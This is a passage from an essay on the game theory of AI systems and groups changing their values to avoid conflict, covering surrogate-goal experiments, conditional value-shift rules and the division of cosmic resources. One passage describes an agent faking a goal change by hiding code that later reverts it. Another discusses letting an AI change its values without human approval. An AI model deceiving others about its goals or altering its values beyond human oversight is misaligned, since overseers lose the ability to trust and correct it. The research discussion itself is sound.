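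The three-step method hides the nature of the threat from the model that makes the final choice, but doesn't change what that model wants. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model would be less likely to give in if it knew the threat was harmless to the user. A delegate that still cares only about the original goals has the same reason to ignore a surrogate threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step method close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the models tested. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers also worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from a more powerful model.

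The researchers then checked whether the new goal interfered with other behavior. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a fire in a house with cash inside. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's chance of acting to save the money.

| Method | Average change in behavior |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
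| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10 points |

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard ability tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall because it is nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects.

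This is encouraging evidence about Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with other goals, but the tests were narrow. The models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, so the researchers prompted them to give in to severe and credible ones. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real target might be able to fight a negative ad campaign with ads of its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

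The experiments also had no live threateners, so they tested whether the agent responded as intended, not whether a threatener would believe it and switch to burning money. A comparable test for a mutual shift of values would have to show that an agent had stopped competing for a region, that its rival noticed, and that the rival then stopped spending to defend its own region. The experiments on surrogate goals provide no direct evidence on any of these three points.

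### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026, is mainly about how people or early AI systems might make such arrangements impossible. One of its examples is simulated conflict, in which two agents bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. An agent that has already bound itself to fight a real war can't make this agreement.

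The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that the threats will later be harmless, it has less reason for restraint.

The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, and whether giving them information about the subject helps. It also describes how a sensible precaution could backfire. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems kills everyone who could approve, a surviving system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human. That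 exception wouldn't cover the shift in the contest, where each system loses interest in something it used to want. A system under such a rule could still promise to leave its rival's region alone, but it couldn't stop wanting that region.

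## Whether rivals would make the shift, and who moves where

In the contest over regions A and B, both systems double their payoffs if each loses interest in a different region. But a system can only change its own values. Suppose system 1 loses interest in B while system 2 still values each region at 1/2. System 2 takes B with a token effort. The two still fight over A, and each gets 1/8 from it, so system 1 ends up with 1/8 in total and system 2 with 5/8. The table shows the payoffs of systems 1 and 2, in that order, measured by their original values.

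| | System 2 shifts | System 2 keeps its values |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 shifts | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8, 5/8 |
| System 1 keeps its values | 5/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Whatever system 2 does, system 1 does better by keeping its values. It gets 5/8 instead of 1/2 if system 2 shifts, and 1/4 instead of 1/8 if system 2 doesn't. The same is true of system 2, so both keep their values and get 1/4, although each would get 1/2 if both shifted. This is a prisoner's dilemma about whether to shift values. We should use the original values to predict the choice, because a system still holds them while it is deciding.

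A system that shifts always loses 1/8, which is what it could expect from fighting over the region it gives up. Its rival always gains 3/8, because it gets a region worth 1/2 with almost no effort, instead of the 1/8 it could expect from fighting. The dilemma remains even if system 1 moves its weight from B to A instead of just dropping it. System 1 then fights harder for A, and if system 2 keeps its values, system 1 ends up with 1/9 and system 2 with 5/9.

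One system may risk much more than the other by going first. In the standard example, where the systems value A at 0.9 and 0.6, system 1 can expect only 0.004 from fighting over B, so it loses almost nothing by dropping B alone. System 2 would lose 0.096 by dropping A alone. System 1 can therefore go first with little risk, but doing so gives system 2 no more reason to follow.

Small steps also reduce the risk of going first, because a system risks only one step at a time. In the equal contest, if system 1 visibly lowers its value for B from 0.5 to 0.4, it loses only about 0.0015, while system 2 gains about 0.029. System 1 was already spending the amount that suited it best, so spending a little less hardly hurts it, but it makes system 2's fight for B easier. If system 2 responds with the same step in A, both are about 0.028 better off. Later steps bring larger losses. In the last one, from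 0.1 to 0, the system that moves loses 0.069 and its rival gains 0.153. But if both know which step is the last, neither has a reason to take it, and the same reasoning then applies to the step before.

### Shifting only if the rival does

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a solution to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma that also works in the contest. Each player tells its representative to cooperate if the other player's instruction is identical to this one, and to defect otherwise. In the contest, each system would adopt a rule to change its values if the rival has the same rule, and to keep them otherwise. If both adopt the rule, both get 1/2. If system 2 adopts anything else, system 1 keeps its values and gets at least the 1/4 it would have had anyway. A system therefore never does worse with the rule than it would by keeping its values, and a system that abandons the rule while its rival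 still has it drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

The rule compares texts because predicting behavior directly can fail. If each system ran the other's rule to find out what it would do, each rule would keep running the other and neither would finish. The two systems also have to give up different regions, so their rules would not match if each named the region to drop. Oesterheld and Conitzer write a single text that takes the player's number as an input, and such a text could have player 1 drop B and player 2 drop A. The method's weakness is that any difference in wording, even a harmless one, cancels the deal. Each system must also be able to read the other's rule and be sure that it controls the other's values.

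A system can instead build the condition into what it wants. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1974 that players in a prisoner's dilemma might adopt "Assurance Game" preferences. A player with these preferences wants to cooperate if the other player cooperates and to defect if the other defects, and prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the contest, system 1 originally prefers taking B from a rival that has given up A (5/8) to a peaceful division (1/2). To acquire Assurance preferences, it only has to reverse that ranking. It would still want B, but it wouldn't want to take it from a rival that left A alone. This is a much smaller change than losing all interest in B, although numbers attached to regions can't express it, because it depends on how the rival behaves.

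If both systems adopt these preferences, fighting is still an equilibrium, since each would fight if it expected the other to. But both prefer the peaceful division, so they could reasonably expect to reach it. Neither gains by refusing to adopt the preferences, because a rival that has them will fight anyone who means to fight. *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (Raub, 1990) extends the idea to any number of players, who first choose their preferences and then act on them. Under fairly general conditions, it is an approximate equilibrium for everyone to choose a generalized version of Sen's preferences, meaning no one can gain more than a small amount by choosing differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Raub's approach requires knowing what would happen if nobody changed their preferences. This is easy in a prisoner's dilemma,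 but not in a dispute like the one over the desert, where nobody can predict who will back down.

In the contest, no amount of caring about the rival's payoff will make a system shift only when the rival does. Shifting lowers the system's own payoff by 1/8 and raises the rival's by 3/8. A system that weights the rival's payoff at more than a third of its own will therefore shift even if the rival doesn't, which lets the rival exploit it, and a system that gives it less weight than that will never shift.

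Altruism can work in other prisoner's dilemmas. *Strategic Choice of Preferences* (Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, 2011) models people who learn over a lifetime which "persona," such as a mood or an emotional attitude, best serves their underlying preferences. These personas are binding and hard to fake, so other people can respond to them. In some dilemmas, a player gives up less by cooperating, relative to what the other player gains, if the other player also cooperates. In these dilemmas, a moderate altruist will cooperate with another altruist and defect against a selfish player. Each player then has a selfish reason to become an altruist, even if they meet only once.

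Wolpert and colleagues also find that this cooperation is fragile, and that paying people to cooperate can make them stop. This can happen when the payment leads altruists to cooperate with selfish players too, which makes selfishness the better strategy. They also find that the more two players gain from cooperating, the more fragile their cooperation is. If mutual defection becomes worse for both players, for example, an altruist is more likely to put up with a defector.

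These moods last long enough for a conversation, but maybe not long enough to sustain a division of resources. Wolpert and colleagues cite evidence that people reject unfair offers much more often when they have little time to decide. With more time, they can talk themselves out of the persona that made them refuse.

### When visible preferences favor cooperation

Economists have also asked which preferences would survive if nobody chose them deliberately. In the indirect evolutionary approach, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If others can see someone's preferences, they may treat that person differently, so wanting something other than material payoff can increase that person's material payoff.

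*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake, and each one's fishing makes the other's less productive. If both care only about their own payoffs, each gets 16. If one of them is spiteful and subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own when deciding how much to fish, that person fishes more. The other sees this and fishes less. The spiteful person gets about 16.02 and the other about 14.98, so spite can spread. The only stable attitude in this model is a milder spite that subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff. When everyone has it, each gets about 15.6, less than if everyone were selfish.

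The result reverses when each person's work makes the other's more productive. With the same numbers otherwise, the stable attitude is altruism that counts the other's payoff at 1/3, which raises each person's payoff from about 44.4 to 46.9. An altruist visibly works harder, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too. According to Alger, visible preferences evolve toward spite when one person's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, and toward altruism when it makes the other's more worthwhile. Lecouteux (2017), in *Micro-microfoundations*, finds the same pattern when players choose their preferences deliberately. He therefore suggests that climate agreements should set technology standards, rather than pollution-cutting targets, and back them with trade sanctions, because each country would then have more reason to join when others do.

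A contest for a single region has both features. The stronger contestant relaxes when its rival retreats, and the weaker one gives up when pressed. In the standard example, system 1 is the stronger contestant for A. The table shows what each system gets from A, measured by its original values, after one of them visibly changes how much it values A.

| Visible change | System 1's payoff from A | System 2's payoff from A |
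|---|---|---|
| None (values of 0.9 and 0.6) | 0.324 | 0.096 |
| System 2 lowers its value to 0.45 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| System 1 raises its value to 1.8 | 0.338 | 0.038 |

When only system 2 lowers its value for A, both systems gain, judged by their original values. System 1 responds by cutting its spending on A from 0.216 to 0.2, which more than makes up for system 2's lower chance of winning A. Nash-welfare division never allows such a gain, because it has no waste to remove. But system 1 also has an incentive to raise its value for A, since that discourages system 2 from competing for it. Two equally matched systems have neither incentive, because a small change in one system's value has almost no effect on its rival's spending.

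These results depend on each system being able to see changes in the other's values. If system 2 lowered its value for A to 0.45 without system 1 noticing, system 1 would keep spending 0.216, and system 2's payoff would fall from 0.096 to about 0.089. Alger reports that in large populations whose members can't see each other's preferences, caring only about one's own payoff is stable.

The outcome also depends on how preferences are set. *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) compares two explanations of why sellers might care about sales as well as profit. If evolution selects the sellers' preferences, two competitors come to value sales for their own sake. When production costs almost nothing, each sells 0.4 units instead of 1/3, and its profit before fixed costs drops from 0.111 to 0.08. If the owners instead hire managers and choose how much to pay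 them per sale, the market outcome is the same as without managers. A manager whose pay doesn't depend on the rival's sales won't react to them, so each owner in effect picks an amount to sell. If only one owner can hire such a manager, that owner sells 1/2 and the other cuts back.

Visible preferences thus work by making a rival adjust, and the rival can refuse. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* models agents that can either maximize some set of preferences or commit to a fixed action and ignore what the other agent wants. Altruism or spite is then no longer the only stable outcome. If there is only one game to play and sophisticated strategies carry *complexity costs*, meaning mental and energetic costs, evolution favors the fixed action that selfish players would have chosen. If agents face many different games, learning a separate action for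 each adds its own cost. In numerical experiments, a large enough cost of this kind brought populations back to altruistic or spiteful preferences that apply in every game.

The same paper discusses a "secret handshake," in which a few mutants cooperate with each other but act like everyone else toward ordinary agents. Without complexity costs, such mutants can invade any population that wastes resources. The conditional rule for changing values is a kind of handshake, because a system that follows it changes its values only for rivals with the same rule. The rule could therefore spread from a small start. But the handshake takes more thought than a fixed action, and complexity costs can be enough to keep it out.

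### An agent that edits its own goals

People can't easily choose what to want, but an artificial agent might be able to. Miller and colleagues list three conditions that would usually have to hold for an agent to change its goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and the others must be able to see at least part of its goals. An agent much more powerful than everyone else doesn't meet the second condition and would keep its goals. In the contest, a system that shifts alone doesn't meet the first condition, while one that shifts under the conditional rule meets all three.

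Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could make its goals visible by showing its code. Agents could also agree to use a program that reads their code and reveals only their goals. An agent spread over many light-years might reveal its goals even against its will, because it would have to store its code in many places and would struggle to coordinate a deception.

But an agent serves its old goals best if others believe it has changed when it hasn't. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that really changes its goals but hides a virus near its code that will later change them back. Once changed, the agent wouldn't want to change back, so it would spend resources searching itself for such a virus. Its rivals would also worry about one, and might keep guarding their regions.

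A second risk is that a series of changes, each an improvement when the agent makes it, can end in an outcome that is terrible by its original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. They ally and both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, and each expects to get more of what it originally wanted. Then they meet a third agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the agent that originally wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

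The paperclip agent could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept another one that was worse by its original goals. But a partner will trust a new goal less if the agent's original goals still affect when it can change again.

Competition could wear down agents' goals even without threats. Miller and colleagues consider many agents with the same technology that meet in pairs every day and cooperate only if each can see that the other's goals favor cooperation. The more weight an agent gives to being a good partner, the more resources it gets, and an agent that falls slightly behind dies. If the agents can't agree on a limit, nearly all the weight in their goals ends up on influencing one another. The survivors keep almost nothing of what they originally wanted, whereas a mutual shift of values leaves each system with a region it wanted from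 the start.

### Shifting together without contact

Two systems that reason in the same way might not need a conditional rule. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the two will make the same choice, so each can treat its own decision as evidence about the other's. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news, which here is cooperating. In the contest, a system loses 1/8 by shifting its values and gains 3/8 if its rival shifts. By evidential reasoning, it should shift if doing so raises the probability that its rival shifts by more than 1/3. Under standard causal decision theory, it should keep its values, because its choice doesn't affect its rival's.

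Evolution can produce something similar. Alger shows that when individuals meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance, as relatives do, evolution favors what she calls *Homo moralis*, even if preferences are hidden. *Homo moralis* gives some weight to its actual payoff and the rest to the payoff it would get if the other individual did the same thing. In the contest, it would make the shift if it gave more than a third of the weight to that second payoff.

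Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies evidential reasoning to agents too far apart in the universe to ever interact. The agents keep their own values but spend some of their resources on what the others want, and take this as evidence that the others are doing the same. In one example, there are two kinds of agents, and each can invest in either kind's values with diminishing returns. The gains from trade shrink to zero as an agent becomes certain that the others share its values. If returns follow a square root, the gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability that the agent assigns to the others being of the other kind. If returns follow a logarithm, they shrink more slowly.

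The two systems also have to act differently, even though they are similar. If they reason identically and both drop B, they fight over A and leave B unused, so each gets 1/8, half of what it had before. If each picks a region at random, they choose different regions half the time and get 1/2 each, and otherwise get 1/8 each. The average is 5/16, which is better than 1/4 but well below the 1/2 they could each get by coordinating.

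### More than two parties

With more than two parties, a system can leave one rival's region only to crowd into another's. Suppose two systems want only A and a third wants only B. Nash-welfare division gives the first two half of A each and the third all of B, for a total value of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2. If one of the first two comes to want only B, the total by adopted values is still 2, because B is now split instead of A. If it comes to want only C, which nobody else wants, every system gets everything it wants and the total rises to 3. By original values, the mover's share is worth nothing in either case, and the total falls to 1.5 if it moves to B and stays at 2 if it moves to C.

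The move to B could also be part of a deal, in which the two systems that want A would together gain 1/2 by their adopted values, all at the expense of the system that wanted B. Treutlein finds a similar problem in cooperation between distant agents. Two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and some compromises that include everyone are unstable because a smaller group could do better by itself. Several systems making a mutual shift therefore have to specify where each will go and include everyone affected.

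Without such a plan, systems often crowd into the same regions. Suppose ten systems value ten regions equally, and each comes to want only one region, picked at random. The chance that nobody picks a particular region is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so on average the systems want only about 6.5 of the regions. Each system's expected share under Nash-welfare division rises from 0.1 to about 0.65 when measured by its adopted values. Measured by its original values, the share falls by about 35%, to about 0.065, if the unwanted regions lie unused.

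Keeping a small weight on every region prevents this loss. If each system puts 99% of its value on the region it picked and spreads the rest over the others, the equal-budget market sells every region, and the total by original values is as high as it was before the shift. The unpicked regions are cheap, and they go to the systems that picked the most crowded region, because their money buys the least there. Suppose three systems pick the same region, no other region attracts as many, and three regions are left over. Each of the three gets a third of the crowded region and the equivalent of one whole unpicked region. This is worth about 0.13 by its original values, more than a system gets when it has its chosen region to itself.

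Even where there is no market, a system loses little by keeping some interest in everything. If each system in the two-party contest keeps a value of 0.01 for the region it gives up, it still makes a small effort to win that region, and its rival has to respond. Each ends up with about 0.49 instead of 0.5.

In a contest among many systems, random choice looks much better than it does in a market. When ten equally matched systems fight over a region worth 0.1 to each of them, each can expect only 0.001, because together they spend nine tenths of the region's value. Fighting over all ten regions leaves each with 0.01. If each instead picks one region at random and drops the rest, its expected payoff is about 0.051 by its original values. That is about five times as much, and about half of the 0.1 each would get if they spread out with one system per region. Systems that choose one after another,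 and can see which regions are already taken, can avoid crowding without any other agreement.

### Who takes the poorer region

Spreading out is harder when the regions aren't equally good. Suppose two systems both value region A at 0.7 and region B at 0.3. If they fight over both regions, each gets 0.25. If one keeps only A and the other keeps only B, they get 0.7 and 0.3, so both do better than by fighting, but each would rather be the one that keeps A. The table shows their payoffs if each has already decided to keep only one region.

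| | System 2 keeps A | System 2 keeps B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 keeps A | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| System 1 keeps B | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.075, 0.075 |

In the only equilibrium that treats the systems alike, each keeps A with probability 5/6 and gets 0.2625 on average. They would get 0.25 by fighting over everything, so competing for A eliminates nearly all of the gain from shifting.

Each system also has an incentive to commit first. If system 2 sees that system 1 has permanently lost interest in B, it gets 0.3 by keeping only B and 0.175 by keeping only A, so it should keep B. But if both hurry to lose interest in B, each gets 0.175, which is worse than if neither had shifted. The conditional rule doesn't settle this, because if each system writes a rule that assigns A to itself, the two texts won't match and both will keep fighting. Miller and colleagues describe the same danger in a negotiation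 over $100. An agent that would hate getting less than 80% will probably get 80% from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing.

Lecouteux uses the 2015 negotiations over Greece's debt to show how hard it is to make such a commitment convincing. He assumes both Athens and Brussels wanted to avoid a default, but each wanted the other to bear the cost, Athens through austerity or Brussels through aid. If Athens cared only about money, its threat to refuse austerity would be a bluff, because it would give in if Brussels held firm. If it cared more about keeping its election promises, it would refuse in any case, and Brussels would do best to provide the aid. The Greek finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, wrote that the government was doing what was right and not bluffing. Lecouteux thinks Varoufakis was probably sincere, but the government accepted austerity after he resigned. A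 change of values gives a party an advantage only if whoever makes the final decision holds the new values.

If both systems accepted a coin toss to decide which takes the poorer region, each would get 0.5 on average. The loser would still get 0.3, more than it could expect from fighting. If the systems can divide the regions further, they don't need the coin toss. System 2 could take all of B, keep its interest in two sevenths of A, and lose interest in the rest of A, which would give each system exactly 0.5 by its original values. System 2 has to keep wanting its part of A, since it wouldn't defend or use a share it no longer cared about.

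The dispute over which system moves where is worst when their values are similar. In the standard example, both systems prefer A, but system 1 would get only 0.1 from B, less than it can expect from fighting. The only split that leaves both better off gives A to system 1 and B to system 2, so they can disagree only about whether to shift at all.

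## Which cosmic resources rival values could leave to one another

Rivals with very different tastes may each get almost everything they want, while those with similar tastes have to settle who takes the poorer region. Most writing on whether real value systems differ that much is about how people might one day divide the stars. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill list four differences that could make trade worthwhile even for a society with very advanced technology.

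Groups can differ in the type and location of the resources they want. Some might want habitable planets or our own solar system, while others might want to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos.

Some groups may be less patient than others. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a resource that becomes available in 1,000 years is worth about 1/21,000 as much as the same resource today. A group with that rate would sell its claim to a distant galaxy for very little, and a group that doesn't discount the future would gladly buy it.

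Groups may also differ in how they treat risk. Nobody may be able to know in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group that cares only about the expected number of galaxies would trade one guaranteed galaxy for a 60% chance of two, and a more cautious group might gladly take the guaranteed galaxy in exchange.

Shipping goods between galaxies may take more resources than making them locally. MacAskill (2025) therefore imagines in *Better Futures* that most of the bargaining would happen before anyone settles space widely, with groups that hold rival values trading claims to resources nobody has reached yet.

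### The Milky Way and everything else

Suppose that most people want a common-sense utopia, a society like ours with plenty of what people now want and without its worst flaws. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would then get a future close to the best possible one by its own values.

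They add that trade might produce this result even if one group were much smaller than the other. In the market with unequal budgets, suppose the majority holds 99% of the money and places 99.9% of its value on the Milky Way, while the utilitarians place almost none there. The majority then spends all its money on the Milky Way, and the utilitarians buy everything else with their 1%.

This works as long as the majority puts at least 99% of its value on the Milky Way, matching its share of the money. If it put half its value on the other galaxies, it would spend about half of all the money on them, and the utilitarians would get only 2% of them. So how much a small group gets depends heavily on whether the large one stays uninterested in distant galaxies.

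### Near resources for everyday values

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) develops a similar arrangement. Everyday values, which the essay calls "mundane," concern things like friends, children and weekend parties. They can be satisfied with human-scale amounts of resources, give more weight to the near future, and are about physical things rather than simulations. Expansive or "exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, call for more of everything without limit and give all times and places equal weight. Most people hold some of each, so the two sides of the bargain may be parts of the same person.

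In a stratified utopia, the resources near Earth go to everyday values and the rest go to expansive values. Nardo pictures shells around Earth. The innermost is our own world without extreme poverty or factory farming. The next ones hold societies where people live much longer, then virtual worlds, and finally matter arranged to suit some idealized value, possibly with nobody there to experience it.

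One could divide time instead, giving everything to everyday values for a million years and to expansive values after that. Nardo prefers to divide space because everyday values, though they need few resources, include concern for distant descendants and holy places. If time were divided, someone would eventually convert those descendants into something else.

In Nardo's example, each side values its favored kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. Scaled to add up to 1, these values are 0.99 and 0.01. An equal split of everything gives each side 0.5, while Nash-welfare division gives each side all of its favored kind, worth 0.99 to it.

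The argument that this will happen has four premises, and Nardo gives each a rough probability.

| Premise | Probability | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% | People die out first, or the sides carry out threats against each other |
| Everyday and expansive values have comparable influence | 50% | One value system, a misaligned AI or an alien civilization dominates |
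| The two sides still want different resources when they divide them | 45% | Everyday values come to include distant resources |
| The division lasts | 30% | Nobody can enforce the agreement, or attack is easier than defense |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Nardo says the estimate could easily shift, and conceded to a commenter that the essay started from an attractive future and worked backward to arguments for it.

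The second premise may be stronger than the argument needs. The Milky Way example worked with budgets of 99 to 1 because the stronger side hardly wanted what it gave up. But the arrangement would fail with a misaligned AI that wanted to turn every galaxy into paperclips, because it would compete for the distant resources too.

Nardo argues for the first premise by considering ways the cosmos might get divided, including markets, bargaining, a ruler with mixed values, and war. War seems the least likely to produce a neat division, but the contest model partly supports Nardo. If two systems with these valuations fought over both kinds of resource, each could expect a value of 0.97, because neither would spend much on the kind it hardly wants. The commenter expected a real war to end with one side taking everything, which would give each side an expected value of only 0.5 if both were equally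 likely to win.

### What changes if everyday values grow

Suppose the everyday system cares about how many resources it has rather than where they are, and that 1% of all resources leaves it 99% satisfied. The expansive system's satisfaction is proportional to its share. If the everyday system takes 1% and the expansive system 99%, each has a satisfaction of 0.99. If the everyday system then comes to want resources without limit, the two will split them equally and each will have a satisfaction of 0.5. Measured by the values each system holds at the time, the sum falls from 1.98 to 1 and the product from 0.98 to 0.25. By its original values, the everyday system gains at most 0.01 from its much larger share, while the expansive system loses 0.49.

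Nardo suggests that everyday value systems might refuse to change because a taste for distant resources would make them compete for things they don't now want. In the equal-budget market, they would give up little by refusing. With the earlier valuations of 0.99 and 0.01, the everyday system could imitate the expansive one as closely as possible while still buying all the near resources. Those would become very cheap, so it could also buy about half of the distant ones. By its original values, its share would rise only from 0.99 to 0.995, while the expansive system's share would fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

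The expansive system could do the same to the everyday one. An agreement to keep their present tastes would therefore protect each from losing 0.49, but each would give up a possible gain of 0.005. Nardo also proposes blocking information from the outer shells, partly because entities there might offer trades or arguments that change what people near Earth want.

Nardo raises the worry that taking 99% of the stars isn't nice to the other value systems. Whether they have grounds for envy depends on why they want so little. If they care about particular places, they prefer their own share and the division is envy-free. If they need only a little of anything, they would slightly prefer the larger share, so the division isn't strictly envy-free, even though it leaves them 99% satisfied.

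### Pressures toward distant resources

Wealth may change what people compete for. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models people who spend their first $400 on basic goods, which soon lose their appeal, and the rest on simulations of themselves, which they never tire of. Someone with $400 has no use for a distant galaxy, but someone with $10,000 would spend 96% of it on simulations and could use as many galaxies as they could get. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the timing of a bargain matters. A Nash bargain made now might satisfy such people with few resources, but once they were rich, their remaining wants would have no limit.

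These wants need not be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who collect galaxies, build shrines to themselves, or try to outdo a rival's galaxy-sized art. They calculate that each year billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn, which is weak evidence that people wouldn't give away a much larger fraction of their wealth even if they were much richer.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that greater abundance could make people less greedy. If two parties with equal shares expect total resources to grow a thousandfold, an equal split makes each 1,000 times richer, while taking 90% makes one of them 1,800 times richer. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the greedy party gains only about 9% more than it would from an equal split, which may not be worth a fight. But if value is proportional to resources, it gains 80% more, and abundance does not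 reduce the incentive to fight. So abundance helps rivals leave resources to one another only if they value additional resources less as they get richer.

Competition may also favor people who want distant resources. Those who care about the far future save more, so their share of wealth tends to grow. Nardo cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that competition will eventually select for groups that plan over very long periods. If this happens before resources are divided, everyday values may have little influence by then. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if people make the big decisions soon, selection won't have time to work.

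In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a harsher kind of selection. He describes "locust-like" value systems that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which no one who wanted to use the galaxy would do. Ordinary rivals can agree to stop a wasteful race because both would rather keep the resources. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn the resources and would leave no region alone.

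Reflection could reduce the difference too. Someone who learns fundamental physics from a superintelligent AI may stop thinking that "here" and "now" are special. People might come to care about AI systems and worry less about whether a mind is physical or simulated. They might also tell an AI to make them as rich as possible, which would lead it to seek distant resources they don't want for themselves.

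Nardo lists several reasons why everyday values may resist these pressures. A replica of Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges wouldn't satisfy people who hold the original sacred. Someone who wants to protect their family will probably reject any process of reflection that would weaken that wish. People who compete for status may prefer scarce land near Earth to abundant galaxies, just as rich people today show off things that are expensive rather than heavy.

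Nardo also notes that the part of a person that likes weekend parties wouldn't be excited to learn that the universe was ten times larger. But this is a reaction to a thought experiment, and people might behave differently if someone actually offered them a galaxy.

### Caring what happens in a rival's region

In the examples so far, each system has cared only about its own share, but many moral views also concern what other people do with theirs. The commenter on Nardo's essay describes one person who sees wild nature as full of terrible suffering and another who thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment would be torture. Giving each person a region wouldn't satisfy either, because each would still object to the other's region.

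Nardo replies that people who worry about suffering on that scale usually care about total amounts, so the distant resources should matter much more to them than Earth does. Nardo concedes that the argument doesn't cover disputes over one place. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

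A rival can also exploit this kind of concern. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. If people spent 1% of all resources carrying out such threats, and harm counted 100 times as much as an equal amount of good, the harm would outweigh the good from the other 99%. Separate regions don't protect Bob, because Alice can mistreat animals in her own region.

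### Rivals who want everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that trade helps much when both sides value all resources equally and without limit, because neither side has a reason to prefer one region over another. The two sides could still look for a "hybrid good," a single use of resources that both value highly. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might build a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If it achieved 80% of what each wanted, both would get 0.8 instead of the 0.5 they would get from an even split. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

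Views on which every bit of matter should produce as much value as possible are less likely to be compatible, because each has a very specific ideal. Even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

Trade between two such parties can at most double what each gets, since an equal split already gives each party half of the most it could get. The same limit applies if they specialize in different regions. With 100 parties, trade could multiply what each gets by up to 100, but to approach that limit, a hybrid good would have to be nearly ideal according to 100 different views.

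Views that seem close can gain less from trade than views that seem far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. If Annie and Bob each value land for temples at 0.9 and wilderness at 0.1, and Claudia has the opposite values, then Annie and Claudia can each get 0.9, but Annie and Bob can get only 0.5 each.

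Bob could escape this conflict by changing his values in one of two ways. If he came to care about wilderness as Claudia does, Annie would get the temple land, and Bob's share would be worth 0.9 by his adopted values and 0.1 by his original ones. If he adopted Annie's god instead, every temple would serve them both, and they would not need to divide the land. But that outcome might be worth nothing by his original values, because every temple would honor the wrong god. Converging on one use of resources is much more attractive if everyone already values that use a little.

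### Converging on a shared good

A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Forethought argues that such goods could matter greatly in dividing the cosmos. In the market, a larger share for one party leaves less for the others, but spending on a moral public good benefits everyone who values it.

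In Forethought's example, each of a million people owns a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium," meaning whatever they all value, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else.

If each galaxy of a person's own simulations is worth 1 to that person, everyone gets 1 without cooperation. If they all switch to consensium, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth 0.001 each, for a total of 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their original values.

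Specializing can't do this, because all galaxies are equally good for running simulations. But suppose each person came to care only about what happened in their own galaxy, and another group of a million people came to want only consensium. The table shows what each person would get under these changes and under the alternatives, as a fraction of what they would get if all million galaxies served their values perfectly.

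| What the million people do | By original values | By adopted values |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their values and simulate themselves | 0.000001 | – |
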